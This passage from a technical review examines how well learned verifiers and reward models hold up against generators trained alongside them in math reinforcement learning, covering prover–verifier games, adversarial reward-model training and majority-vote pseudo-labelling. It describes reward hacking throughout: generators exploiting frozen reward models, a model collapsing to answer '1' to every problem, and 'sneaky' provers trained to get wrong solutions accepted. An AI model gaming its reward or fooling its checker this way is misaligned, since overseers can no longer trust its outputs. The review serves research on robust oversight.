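The program's precision was 96% (345 of 360), but its recall was only 63% (345 of 549). Its acceptances are therefore fairly reliable labels, but 28% of the responses it rejected were correct and in a form it didn't recognize.

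These figures determined how Cooper trains its reward model. For each problem, the generator writes 16 responses, and Cooper picks one that Math-Verify accepts as the correct example. To make the wrong example, another language model rewrites the correct one so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Cooper keeps the result if Math-Verify rejects it. Cooper doesn't use the generator's own rejected responses because they might well be correct. The reward model then learns to score the correct example above the wrong one.

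The 96% precision comes from a table in which exactly half of the responses are correct. At the same error rates, precision would be 85% for a generator that is right 20% of the time and 72% for one that is right 10% of the time, so the "correct" examples would be least reliable on the hardest problems. The check on wrong examples relies on the program's rejections, which are less reliable than its acceptances. If the rewriting model changed only the format of a correct answer, that answer could pass the check and be labeled incorrect.

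A more basic issue is that the wrong examples don't come from the generator. If the generator starts producing a kind of wrong response that the reward model scores highly, the reward model's training never includes those responses as examples to reject.

Cooper nevertheless avoided the failure it was designed to prevent. With a frozen VerifyRM, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, and at around step 120 accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%. By the final evaluation, accuracy was 29.7%, below the generator's 54.6% before training. When VerifyRM kept learning, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the final accuracy was 58.1%. A second generator, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the same pattern.

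Cooper did only slightly better than training with no reward model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the generator scored 57.5% when rewarded by Math-Verify alone and 58.0% with Cooper. For Llama, the averages were 42.2% and 42.7%. The paper's average for the frozen run with Qwen, 38.9%, appears to be a mistake. The five scores in the same row average 29.2%, which would make the collapse worse than the paper reports.

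Hong and colleagues tracked VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench throughout training. It stayed around 89.7% and varied by less than half a point. This supports their conclusion that continual updates didn't destabilize the reward model, but it can't show that VerifyRM kept up with the generator. The frozen VerifyRM would have stayed at its original 89.4% even while its generator learned to exploit it. This test would therefore hardly have distinguished the two runs, although they ended very differently.

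The verifier's accuracy on the generator's own responses would have shown whether it kept its advantage. Every training problem came with a reference answer, so the researchers could have estimated the share of wrong responses the verifier catches in fresh samples from the generator, using the answer checker and a second model to recheck the responses the checker rejects.

### Self-Trained Verification: one verifier, a stronger generator

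In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), the verifier judges each solution and, if it rejects one, writes feedback that the generator uses to revise it. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the generator has made 20 revisions.

An answer key can label a verifier's verdicts but not its feedback. To train the feedback, Wu and Raghunathan give a copy of the verifier the reference solution, which makes errors easier to find. The verifier then learns to reproduce what that copy would write, without seeing the reference solution. It also receives a separate reward for correct verdicts.

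The experiments tested the method on difficult mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. "Hard" problems were those the model solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, and "hardest" problems were those it never solved. Each group had about 150 test problems. With the unmodified generator, accuracy on hard problems after the final revision was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly.

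That accuracy depends on the verifier's verdicts, its feedback, and how well the generator uses the feedback. Wu and Raghunathan separated the effect of the feedback from that of the verdicts by replacing the verdicts with gold labels. On hard problems, the untrained verifier's feedback added 5.2 points compared with a generic message that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's added another 3.2. So part of the gain came from better feedback.

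The verdicts improved too. At the same acceptance rate, the solutions the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. Some of that difference came from the generator, which produced more correct solutions because it got better feedback. But final accuracy at most doubled, which is too little to explain the whole difference.

The next test used a stronger generator, which had trained on the answer key until it stopped improving. It solved 37.2% of hard problems and 10.8% of the hardest on the first attempt, but its ability to check its own work had improved only marginally during training. Wu and Raghunathan trained a new verifier from this generator's weights, and it again clearly outperformed self-checking. Their method therefore worked at two levels of generator skill. Each trained verifier was paired with its own generator, so the experiment fills in two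 diagonal cells of the cross-round table but does not test whether the first verifier would have kept its advantage over the stronger generator.

They then froze the second verifier and used its feedback to continue training the generator. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two groups of problems. The first row is for the generator before this extra training.

| Training of the generator | First attempt | After 20 revisions |
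|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Plus feedback from itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Plus feedback from the frozen verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even the generator's first attempts, made before any verifier feedback, improved, while the same amount of extra training on the answer key alone did not help. Wu and Raghunathan point out that most of the improvement came from practicing revision rather than from the trained verifier. Feedback from the generator itself produced 6.1 points of the 7.5-point gain.

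The frozen verifier remained useful to the improved generator. Revisions added 12.1 points in the last row, compared with 6.7 in the first. But the generator had also learned to use feedback better, so the larger gain doesn't isolate the verifier's contribution. A comparison without revisions comes closer to isolating it. The generator writes several independent solutions, and the system picks one that the verifier accepts, or a random one if it accepts none. For all three generators in the study, including the one trained with the frozen verifier, selecting with the trained verifier gave better solutions than selecting with the untrained Qwen3-8B. This is direct evidence of an advantage on a new generator's work, although the paper shows it only in charts and doesn't give the two rates.

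However, this setup put little pressure on the verifier. The generator's reward depended on whether its final answer matched the key. A wrong solution that the verifier accepted ended the loop and earned nothing, so training did not reward the generator for finding errors that the verifier misses. Prover–verifier games, by contrast, reward some generators for getting wrong solutions accepted. Cooper's frozen reward model failed when its approval was the whole reward. These results are compatible, and they suggest that a frozen verifier is safer when it guides the generator than when it supplies the reward. Wu and Raghunathan also stopped after one such iteration. They propose retraining the verifier on the improved generator's solutions but have not yet reported results.

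### Measures by run

| Run | Measure of the verifier | Whose solutions | When | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tango, mathematics | Outcome F1, not defined | Current generator's, on training problems | Throughout | Both rates; a frozen verifier for comparison |
| Tango, last letters | F1 for steps and verdicts | Current generator's, on unseen problems | Throughout | Each verifier's score on the other runs' solutions |
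| Tango, ProcessBench | Harmonic mean of two accuracies | Other models' | Once, at the end | The score before training |
| PRIME | Accuracy on pairs of correct and wrong responses | Current generator's | Throughout | Exact values; both rates; old samples |
| *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* | Reward compared with true success | Current agent's, on validation tasks | Throughout | Accuracy of the reward model's judgments |
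| Cooper | Accuracy on VerifyBench | A fixed set of responses | Throughout | Any accuracy on the generator's own responses |
| Self-Trained Verification | Precision of acceptances; accuracy after selection or revision | New solutions from up to three generators | After training | Both rates; a second iteration |

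## Testing the verifier with a generator trained to fool it

Ordinary samples can overstate a verifier's strength because they contain only the errors that the generator happens to make. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of errors but accepts every wrong solution of one kind, which accounts for one error in a thousand. An audit of 300 wrong solutions would probably contain none of that kind. A generator whose whole reward came from the verifier could learn to write only wrong solutions of that kind, which would reduce the catch rate to zero.

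*Odds Law* (2026) defines an adversarial false-acceptance rate, the highest acceptance rate that any generator could achieve with wrong solutions. In the example, this rate is 100%, compared with 5% on ordinary samples. Calculating it exactly for a language model would require searching every possible wrong solution. The practical alternative is to train a generator to produce convincing wrong solutions and record how much training it needs to do so.

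A verifier that does better on ordinary samples can be easier to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to compare responses with reference answers. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But a generator trained with the fine-tuned verifier learned to exploit it and reached a best average score of 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a generator trained with the original verifier.

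### The first prover–verifier games

Research on this kind of test often calls the generator a "prover". *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which the verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth. The goal was a verifier with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, completeness (some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes") and soundness (no prover can do so when the answer is "no").

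In one of their tasks, the verifier had to determine the color of a plus sign in a small image. It could examine only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look.

Anil and colleagues warned that the verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success. The prover's messages may contain a "tell", a superficial feature that gives away the right answer, and the verifier can score well by recognizing it without checking anything. They therefore froze the verifier, then either continued training the prover or optimized its messages directly. Verifiers trained in the game caught at least 99% of false claims, while verifiers trained with a cooperative prover caught none. Both kinds accepted every true claim. (The paper's tables label these figures "precision", but precision can't be zero if the verifier accepts every true claim. The captions call them "specificity", which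 is another name for the catch rate.)

The order of play also matters. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is complete and sound if the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the problem and the prover then responds. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer.

### Helpful and sneaky generators

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models. They used grade-school math problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. A single generator played two roles, helpful and sneaky, as assigned in the prompt. It was rewarded for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

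Their definition of completeness requires the helpful generator to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept each of those solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any generator of the same model class. Neither is achievable with neural networks, so they aimed for approximate versions.

Each round had two phases.

1. The verifier started from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data mixed solutions from the initial generator and the generators of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each.
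2. The generator also started from its original weights and trained against the new verifier, which stayed frozen.

Kirchner and colleagues split the training problems in half, so the verifier and the generator never trained on the same problem. The verifier got the same amount of training in every round, and only its training data changed. So if a later verifier was harder to fool, the cause was the solutions it had trained on, not extra training. Most co-training runs don't allow this conclusion, because they continue from the latest weights and later verifiers have therefore had more training.

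### Training steps until the verifier is fooled

As the rounds went on, the sneaky role needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. But sharing weights with the helpful role might have slowed it down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers, which had no helpful role, against the frozen verifier from each round. They used three reward functions.

| Reward function | What the attacker earns | When the attack succeeds |
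|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | For an above-average verifier score, the margin above average if the solution is wrong, or minus that margin if it is correct; otherwise −1 | 95% of solutions are wrong, and they score as high on average as the helpful generator's correct ones |
| Correctness-gated convincingness | The verifier's score if the solution is wrong; −2 if it is correct | Same as above |
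| Verifier score alone | The verifier's score, whether or not the solution is correct | Accuracy falls below 20% |

Over five rounds, all three attackers generally needed more steps to succeed. Kirchner and colleagues measured verifier size by pretraining compute and found that larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1% of the generator's compute. When the verifier had 0.1%, the relative-convincingness and score-alone attackers could still exploit it until the last round.

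For two of the attackers, the target is the average score of the helpful generator's correct solutions, so their step counts depend on that average as well as on how the verifier scores wrong solutions. If the average rises, the attack takes longer even if the verifier scores wrong solutions as before.

The attacker trained on the verifier's score alone gets no extra reward for a solution being wrong. If correct solutions score at least as well as wrong ones, it fails to fool the verifier, even if the verifier would accept many wrong solutions. It is therefore a weaker test of soundness, but a realistic one for co-training in which the verifier sets the whole reward.

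### Best of n, with half the samples correct

Kirchner and colleagues also tested each verifier without training an attacker. For each problem, they drew up to 2,560 solutions from the current helpful generator and took n/2 correct and n/2 wrong ones. They checked whether the solution with the highest verifier score was correct. Choosing at random would score 50% for any n and, as with balanced accuracy, regardless of the generator's accuracy.

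A larger n makes the test harder in one respect, because the verifier's highest-scoring correct solution has to outscore the most convincing of many wrong ones. Accuracy on this test rose over the rounds. The test leaves out problems with too few correct or too few wrong solutions, so the set of problems can change as the generator improves. This restriction is mild, since at n = 64 a problem needs only 32 wrong solutions out of 2,560 samples.

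Balanced best-of-n uses errors that the helpful generator makes by accident, so it can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and trained the generator only on the verifier's score in every round. The verifiers improved on balanced best-of-n, but only in some cases became harder for the other two kinds of attacker to fool.

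### When the verifier did not become more robust

A verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be because a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Many co-training runs could have the same problem, since they use one model, or two of the same size, for both roles.

When the verifier had only 0.01% of the generator's compute, training became unstable. The generator became less accurate and filled its solutions with repetitive, meaningless phrases. Such a small verifier may be unable to check the mathematics.

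These limits are uncertain because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one verifier size, 0.1% of the generator's compute. When they trained the generator on the verifier's score alone, verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the generator's compute benefited most. Smaller verifiers and those equal in size to the generator benefited less.

The reward function could also prevent steady progress. With correctness-gated convincingness as the training reward, the number of steps the sneaky role needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and didn't start rising until round 5. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the role instead of the error. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of "tell".

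They tested this explanation by training a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the gated reward, the model could easily tell the roles apart throughout. With relative convincingness, it could easily do so by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. A co-training team could run the same check with little compute. If a tiny model can identify the sneaky solutions by style, a high catch rate on them is weak evidence of the verifier's ability to find errors.

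### Human checks

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check too. In their main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgments in total. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful generator's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although it now solved more problems. A generator trained only for correct answers solved even more, but its solutions became harder to judge.

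The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute per solution and became less accurate over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the fall in accuracy, though learning should have raised it.

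GPT-4's ratings support the idea that the errors became subtler. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the wrong solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still scored very low. Later solutions therefore seemed sound except in a few places.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

The helpful generator is less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove it by dividing the generator's work between two models. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A translator then rewrote the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role, where it received the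 correct answer so that it could avoid it.

The faithful translator was right on 56.9% of test problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee's version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They note that its generator did not reason before writing the proof, which may have contributed to the low score.

The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee show only these two rounds and did no human tests. But their design helps with measurement because the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Policy accuracy in that role therefore barely changes between rounds, so a more accurate generator can't explain a rise in the verifier's overall accuracy or F1 on those solutions.

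### What a fixed attack budget shows

A successful attack proves that the verifier accepts some wrong solutions and that a known amount of training is enough to find them. A failed attack proves much less because, as Anil and colleagues point out, convincing false proofs may exist but be hard to find. Kirchner and colleagues call their own attacks "far from complete".

If two verifiers both survive to a fixed limit of 8,000 steps, the test also can't show which is stronger. This is the case for Kirchner and colleagues' 1% verifier after the initial round.

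The choice of attack can matter more than how long it runs, and a weak attack can make a reward model look much harder to fool than it is. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for responses that a reward model scored above average but a larger "gold" model rated as very poor. Ordinary training against the reward model produced such responses for 1.3% of test prompts, even after three times as many steps as gave the best policy. An attacker that also used a second reward model to find responses the first one overrated succeeded on 100% of prompts, with four attempts at each.

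Prompting an attacker without training it takes even less compute. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to hard science questions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 judged them. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet was also instructed to maintain a convincing defense and told that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 of 198. The paper says these rates cover only two specified strategies and do not estimate the worst case.

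A robustness score means little without the search budget used to measure it, because more search can change the result greatly. In a toy experiment, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested a deliberately simple verifier on small programs, using a soundness measure on which a perfect verifier always scores 1.00. The verifier scored 1.00 at the smallest search budget, 0.40 at a budget of 128 and 0.13 at 2,048.

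The attacker's starting model, reward and training settings should stay the same across rounds so that the results can be compared. Running several random seeds would show how much the step count varies by chance, and recording the catch rate at regular intervals would reveal partial weaknesses that a single success threshold would miss. But a fixed attacker becomes a less realistic threat as the co-trained generator improves, so a second attacker should start from the current generator.

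### Robustness by round in later work

Bukharin and colleagues used their attack to improve the reward model. In each round, they added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data as examples to reject, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. The attack succeeded less often each time and stopped working after two rounds.

They also measured how long an ordinary policy could train before it began to exploit the reward model. With the improved reward model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Yet the reward model's score on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The attacker relies on disagreement between reward models, so it can miss responses that fool both. The full procedure also took three times as much compute as ordinary training.

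*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the cross-round comparison described earlier. Its sneaky generator rewrites one correct step of a solution to make it wrong, and a critic judges the new step. A rewritten step counts as wrong only if a solver that usually succeeded from the original step never succeeds from the rewritten one.

The initial critic caught 79.4% of the initial generator's wrong steps but only 67.5% of the next generator's. After one round of training, the critic caught 86.8% of the next generator's wrong steps. The policy shift therefore lowered the catch rate by about 12 points and verifier learning raised it by about 19, more than making up for the stronger generator. Chen and colleagues don't report how the final critic did against any sneaky generator.

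Part of the critic's gain may have come from judging steps more strictly. Its two rates often moved in opposite directions on two fixed benchmarks of human-labeled steps.

| | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial critic | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
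| After round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

Balanced accuracy rose in every round on both benchmarks, so the critic improved overall. But after the first round, it was stricter on PRM800K and more lenient on DeltaBench. Its final catch rate on DeltaBench was 11 points lower than at the start.

Chen and colleagues also found that a sneaky generator can be too weak to be useful for training. The second sneaky generator fooled the improved critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from these contests lowered the critic's accuracy on a third benchmark, ProcessBench, from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator fooled the initial critic 32.5% of the time. When they used data from those contests instead, the resulting critic reached 77.7%.

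*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator and a step-level reward model against each other, switching between them every five updates. Half of the reward model's training data is correct steps, and the other half comes from current and past generators. In the paper's example, the generator's errors progress from miscounting to a subtle mistake in probability. The paper reports how well the final reward model guides other models, but not how hard the reward model was to fool at different stages of training.

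The paper also claims that this reward model stays useful with stronger solvers, while one trained without an adversary can fall behind. Part of the evidence is that, with the Gemma-3-27B solver, the non-adversarial model's reported average is 7.6 points below that of a prompting method. That gap appears to be a mistake, because the non-adversarial model scored higher than the prompting method on four of the five benchmarks and less than a point lower on the other.

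Juneja and colleagues examined the errors their final reward model missed and found that it repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. They suspect that the generator had difficulty producing such errors, so the reward model was trained on few of them. A robustness test using the same generator would probably have missed this weakness too.

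## What runs without gold labels reported

A model that trains without answer keys has to supply its own labels. Researchers who study this kind of training usually choose problems with known answers and use those answers only for measurement, so they can see how often the model's labels are wrong.

### A reward that jumped as accuracy collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a separate verifier, using only majority votes over 32 solutions to each problem. They repeated this on three sets of problems and compared each run with one trained on gold labels.

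Voting worked about as well as gold labels on 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 older competition problems. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as with gold labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with gold labels, and then collapsed.

The training reward jumped at the same moment, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model had improved sharply. By step 1,200, the model was answering "1" to every problem, along with some incoherent text. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree with the majority. The MATH run also collapsed when they trained for more than two passes through the data.

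The researchers tried three remedies for the collapse. The first was to stop training early, using gold labels for 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, to decide when. This worked well because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. The second was to collect all the votes from the original model before training and never update them. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, which suggests that the collapse depends on the model changing its own labels. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which prevented a collapse for three full passes. The reward soon settled around 0.9, and the researchers suspect this left the model little to gain from exploiting it.

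### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

Later studies measure the accuracy of the pseudo-labels directly. Label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label matches the gold answer. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that get the same reward as they would with a gold label.

If the pseudo-label is right, every reward for that problem is right. If it is wrong, solutions that match it earn 1 when they should earn 0, and correct solutions earn 0 when they should earn 1, but all other solutions correctly earn 0, as in the first section's example. Pan and colleagues call these correct zeros "lucky hits", a term they take from *TTRL* (2025), which introduced the version of majority-vote training they use for comparison.

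Let L be the label accuracy. Among the problems with wrong labels, let m be the average share of solutions that match the majority, and g the average share that are correct. Then

reward accuracy = L + (1 − L)(1 − m − g).

The table shows three invented problems with 32 solutions each. The majority is wrong in all three.

| | Match the wrong majority | Correct | Other wrong answers | Reward accuracy |
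|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 5 | 2 | 25 | 78% |
| More agreement | 14 | 6 | 12 | 38% |
| Near unanimity | 30 | 0 | 2 | 6% |

Reward accuracy can therefore fall a long way without any change in label accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' majority-vote run with Qwen3-1.7B, label accuracy stayed around 70% while reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%. By the formula, the share of rewards on mislabeled problems that were wrong rose from about one in six to two in three. If the answers had become unanimous, reward accuracy would have fallen to 70%.

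High reward accuracy can also be misleading. On the scattered problem, 78% of the rewards are right, but all five solutions that receive a 1 are wrong, and both correct solutions receive a 0. Reward accuracy is the overall accuracy of the vote treated as a verifier, so it has the weakness described in the second section. On problems the generator almost never solves, giving every solution a 0 would score close to 100%. A more useful report would also state what share of the rewarded solutions are correct.

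*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which the generator's accuracy fell to zero despite lucky hits. The generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on AIME25, a set of competition problems that is very hard for a model of its size. Its pseudo-labels were almost always wrong, and the share of solutions that gave the most common answer rose to nearly 100%.

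Some measures can show this kind of convergence as it happens, without gold labels. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the share of solutions to each problem that give the leading answer and how often that answer has recently changed. Both measures are easy to compute and warn that a problem's label is becoming fixed. They can't show whether the label is right, because the majority is large and stable both when the model has mastered a problem and when it has settled on a mistake.

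### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority voting works surprisingly well given that 30% of its labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation other than lucky hits. Each training step combines the rewards for many problems into one update to the model's weights. They found that a problem's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch.

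A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that majority votes and gold labels would each produce from the same solutions. On all five models, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the majority-vote update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

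They also flipped some gold labels on purpose. Flipping up to 30% at random did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a single rule did. The rule marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong solutions as correct, so all the errors favored short solutions.

This matters for co-training because a verifier's mistakes are likely to be systematic. If it misses a certain kind of gap in a proof, it will miss it on many problems. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards from a learned reward model matched the gold update measurably less well than majority votes did. So a verifier could make fewer errors than majority voting and still produce worse updates.

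The result applies to single updates and does not guarantee a good outcome after hundreds of them. Wilson and colleagues tabulate the errors only for checkpoints from the first 20 steps, and training with gold labels still ended ahead. Shafayat and colleagues' model took hundreds of steps to reach "always answer 1", an extreme example of an error shared by every problem.

### CoVerRL: a rising catch rate

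CoVerRL adds a verifier to majority voting and keeps a problem only if most of the verifier's verdicts on the majority answer are positive. In the run with Qwen3-1.7B, label accuracy rose from 75% to about 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. But for Qwen2.5-7B, reward accuracy averaged 90.3% for first attempts and 87.7% when verdicts and revised solutions are included.

Pan and colleagues also report both of the verifier's error rates during training, which few papers do. The catch rate rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the verifier discarded about 5% of correct samples throughout. The sum of the catch rate and the correct-acceptance rate rose from about 1.17 to 1.45. The samples appear to be whole problems, since the paper also sorts them by the size of the majority. If so, these rates describe the vote among several verdicts, not a single verdict.

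We can work out how this affects label accuracy from the formula for accuracy after filtering. Suppose the majority is right on 70 of 100 problems.

| | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Label accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% |
| Catch rate 22% | 66.5 of 70 | 23.4 of 30 | 74% |
| Catch rate 50% | 66.5 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 82% |

The verifier's progress alone would raise label accuracy from 74% to 82%. Reaching 88% would also require the majority answer to be right on about 79 of 100 problems, so part of the rise must have come from better votes by the generator. Half of the wrong majority answers still pass the filter, and the system rewards every solution that matches them.

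These estimates assume that the reported label accuracy covers only the problems that survive the filter. The paper implies this when it explains that a simpler filter raises label accuracy by removing doubtful problems. If the assumption holds, comparing CoVerRL's 88% with majority voting's 70% overstates the difference in vote quality, which would be closer to 79% against 70%.

The simpler filter dropped problems on which fewer than 10% or 20% of solutions agreed. It helped early in training and then stopped making a difference, because training makes answers more alike and nearly every problem eventually passes. CoVerRL's verifier was still useful at that stage, though less so for wrong answers that many solutions shared. After 100 steps, it caught about 40% of the wrong answers that had more than 20% of the vote.

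This is good evidence that a verifier can gain ground on a generator trained alongside it, because the catch rate is measured on the current generator's solutions and the high correct-acceptance rate means the verifier wasn't just rejecting more of everything. But the verifier's catch rate started at only 22%, and improving from there is probably easier than holding a rate of 90%. Pan and colleagues' chart also covers only one model and three periods: steps 0–50, 50–100 and 100–234. Training went through the same problems twice, so the model had already seen most of the problems in the last period. That may not have helped the verifier much, because its earlier training would have taught it to accept whatever answer was in the majority at the time.

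Results on a fixed test agree with this. All three verifiers' scores rose by about 10 points on the mathematics part of RewardBench, whose solutions do not come from the models being trained. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0. The solutions were the same before and after training, so the improvement must come from the verifiers.

### CoVerRL's verdicts on separate problems

The paper's main figures for the verifier are overall accuracies on four benchmarks, which need to be compared with the accuracy of a constant verdict, as the second section explained. That comparison makes sense only if the verifier judged the same solutions that the generator's reported accuracy describes. Pan and colleagues never say explicitly that it did, but their test procedure strongly suggests it. The model writes a solution, verifies it once and revises it if the verdict is negative, so it verifies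 only first attempts. The generator's reported accuracy also describes first attempts.

Each cell gives the trained verifier's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the better constant verdict, in percent.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.2 / 69.0 | 77.2 / 55.9 | 86.5 / 76.8 |
| AMC | 64.4 / 64.0 | 76.2 / 71.7 | 70.9 / 52.4 |
| AIME24 | 48.9 / 90.2 | 75.6 / 83.7 | 58.8 / 85.4 |
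| GPQA (science questions) | 57.9 / 67.1 | 55.2 / 67.7 | 58.4 / 63.8 |

All three verifiers beat the constant verdict on MATH500 and AMC, although Qwen3-1.7B's margin on AMC was negligible. None beat it on AIME24 or GPQA. These results show that the verifiers have an advantage on problems like those in their training set, but it is uncertain whether they keep it on harder or different problems.

The AIME24 figures show that the verifiers got better at catching wrong solutions. When nearly all solutions are wrong, overall verdict accuracy confines the catch rate to a narrow range. With verdict accuracy A and policy accuracy p, the catch rate lies between (A − p)/(1 − p) and A/(1 − p). The lower limit applies if the verifier accepts every correct solution, and the upper limit if it accepts none of them.

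| Catch rate on AIME24 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8–12% | 43–54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54–58% | 71–90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8–14% | 52–69% |

The catch rate rose in all three cases, even though the generators had also improved, but the share of correct solutions the verifiers rejected is unknown. If Qwen2.5-7B's verifier accepted 90% of correct solutions, it would have a clear advantage, but if it accepted only 20%, filtering by its verdicts would make accuracy worse. The correct-acceptance rate on AIME24 is needed to tell these cases apart.

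### How much the trained verifier contributed

Pan and colleagues removed parts of CoVerRL one at a time. These are the MATH500 results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| CoVerRL | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Without filtering by verdicts | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Without training the verifier | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| With the original clipping limit | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Majority voting only | 65.1% | 65.0% |

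Without verifier training, the generator did no better than with majority voting alone, and revising solutions no longer helped. The filter accounts for only 1.9 points at the first attempt, so much of the benefit seems to come from practice in verifying and correcting solutions.

Part of CoVerRL's lead over majority voting also comes from the clipping limit, which restricts how much one update can raise the probability of a response. Pan and colleagues used a higher limit for CoVerRL to keep its output from becoming too repetitive, but kept the original limit for majority voting, which collapsed with the higher one. With the same limit for both, CoVerRL's lead at the first attempt shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.7. Being able to tolerate the higher limit is still an advantage of CoVerRL.

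In the experiment with unbalanced examples mentioned in the second section, Llama-3.2-3B came to reject nearly everything as a verifier. This also damaged its performance as a generator. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero because the model tried to "correct" solutions that were already correct. First-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

Pan and colleagues think the imbalance was the cause. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, so the verifier learned much more from the wrong ones. But the experiment also used a different training algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

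The verifier collapsed in a different way when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict. Within 100 steps, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to a single stock sentence, and its accuracy stayed well below that of the reasoning verifier. Response length is a useful warning sign because it is easy to record.

### TTRL-CoCoV: an error rate with no stated reference

Li and colleagues' method, TTRL-CoCoV, uses the verifier to choose a label only when fewer than 40% of solutions agree. If at least 60% agree, the most common answer becomes the label, and the verifier trains on it. Between 40% and 60%, the most common answer is still the label, but the verifier is neither used nor trained. Below 40%, the verifier tests up to five candidate answers eight times each. Of the candidates that pass more than half of their tests, the one with the most votes becomes the label.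 If none pass, the system skips the problem. The verifier sees only the candidate answer and checks it against the conditions of the problem, so it can't detect when faulty reasoning led to a right answer.

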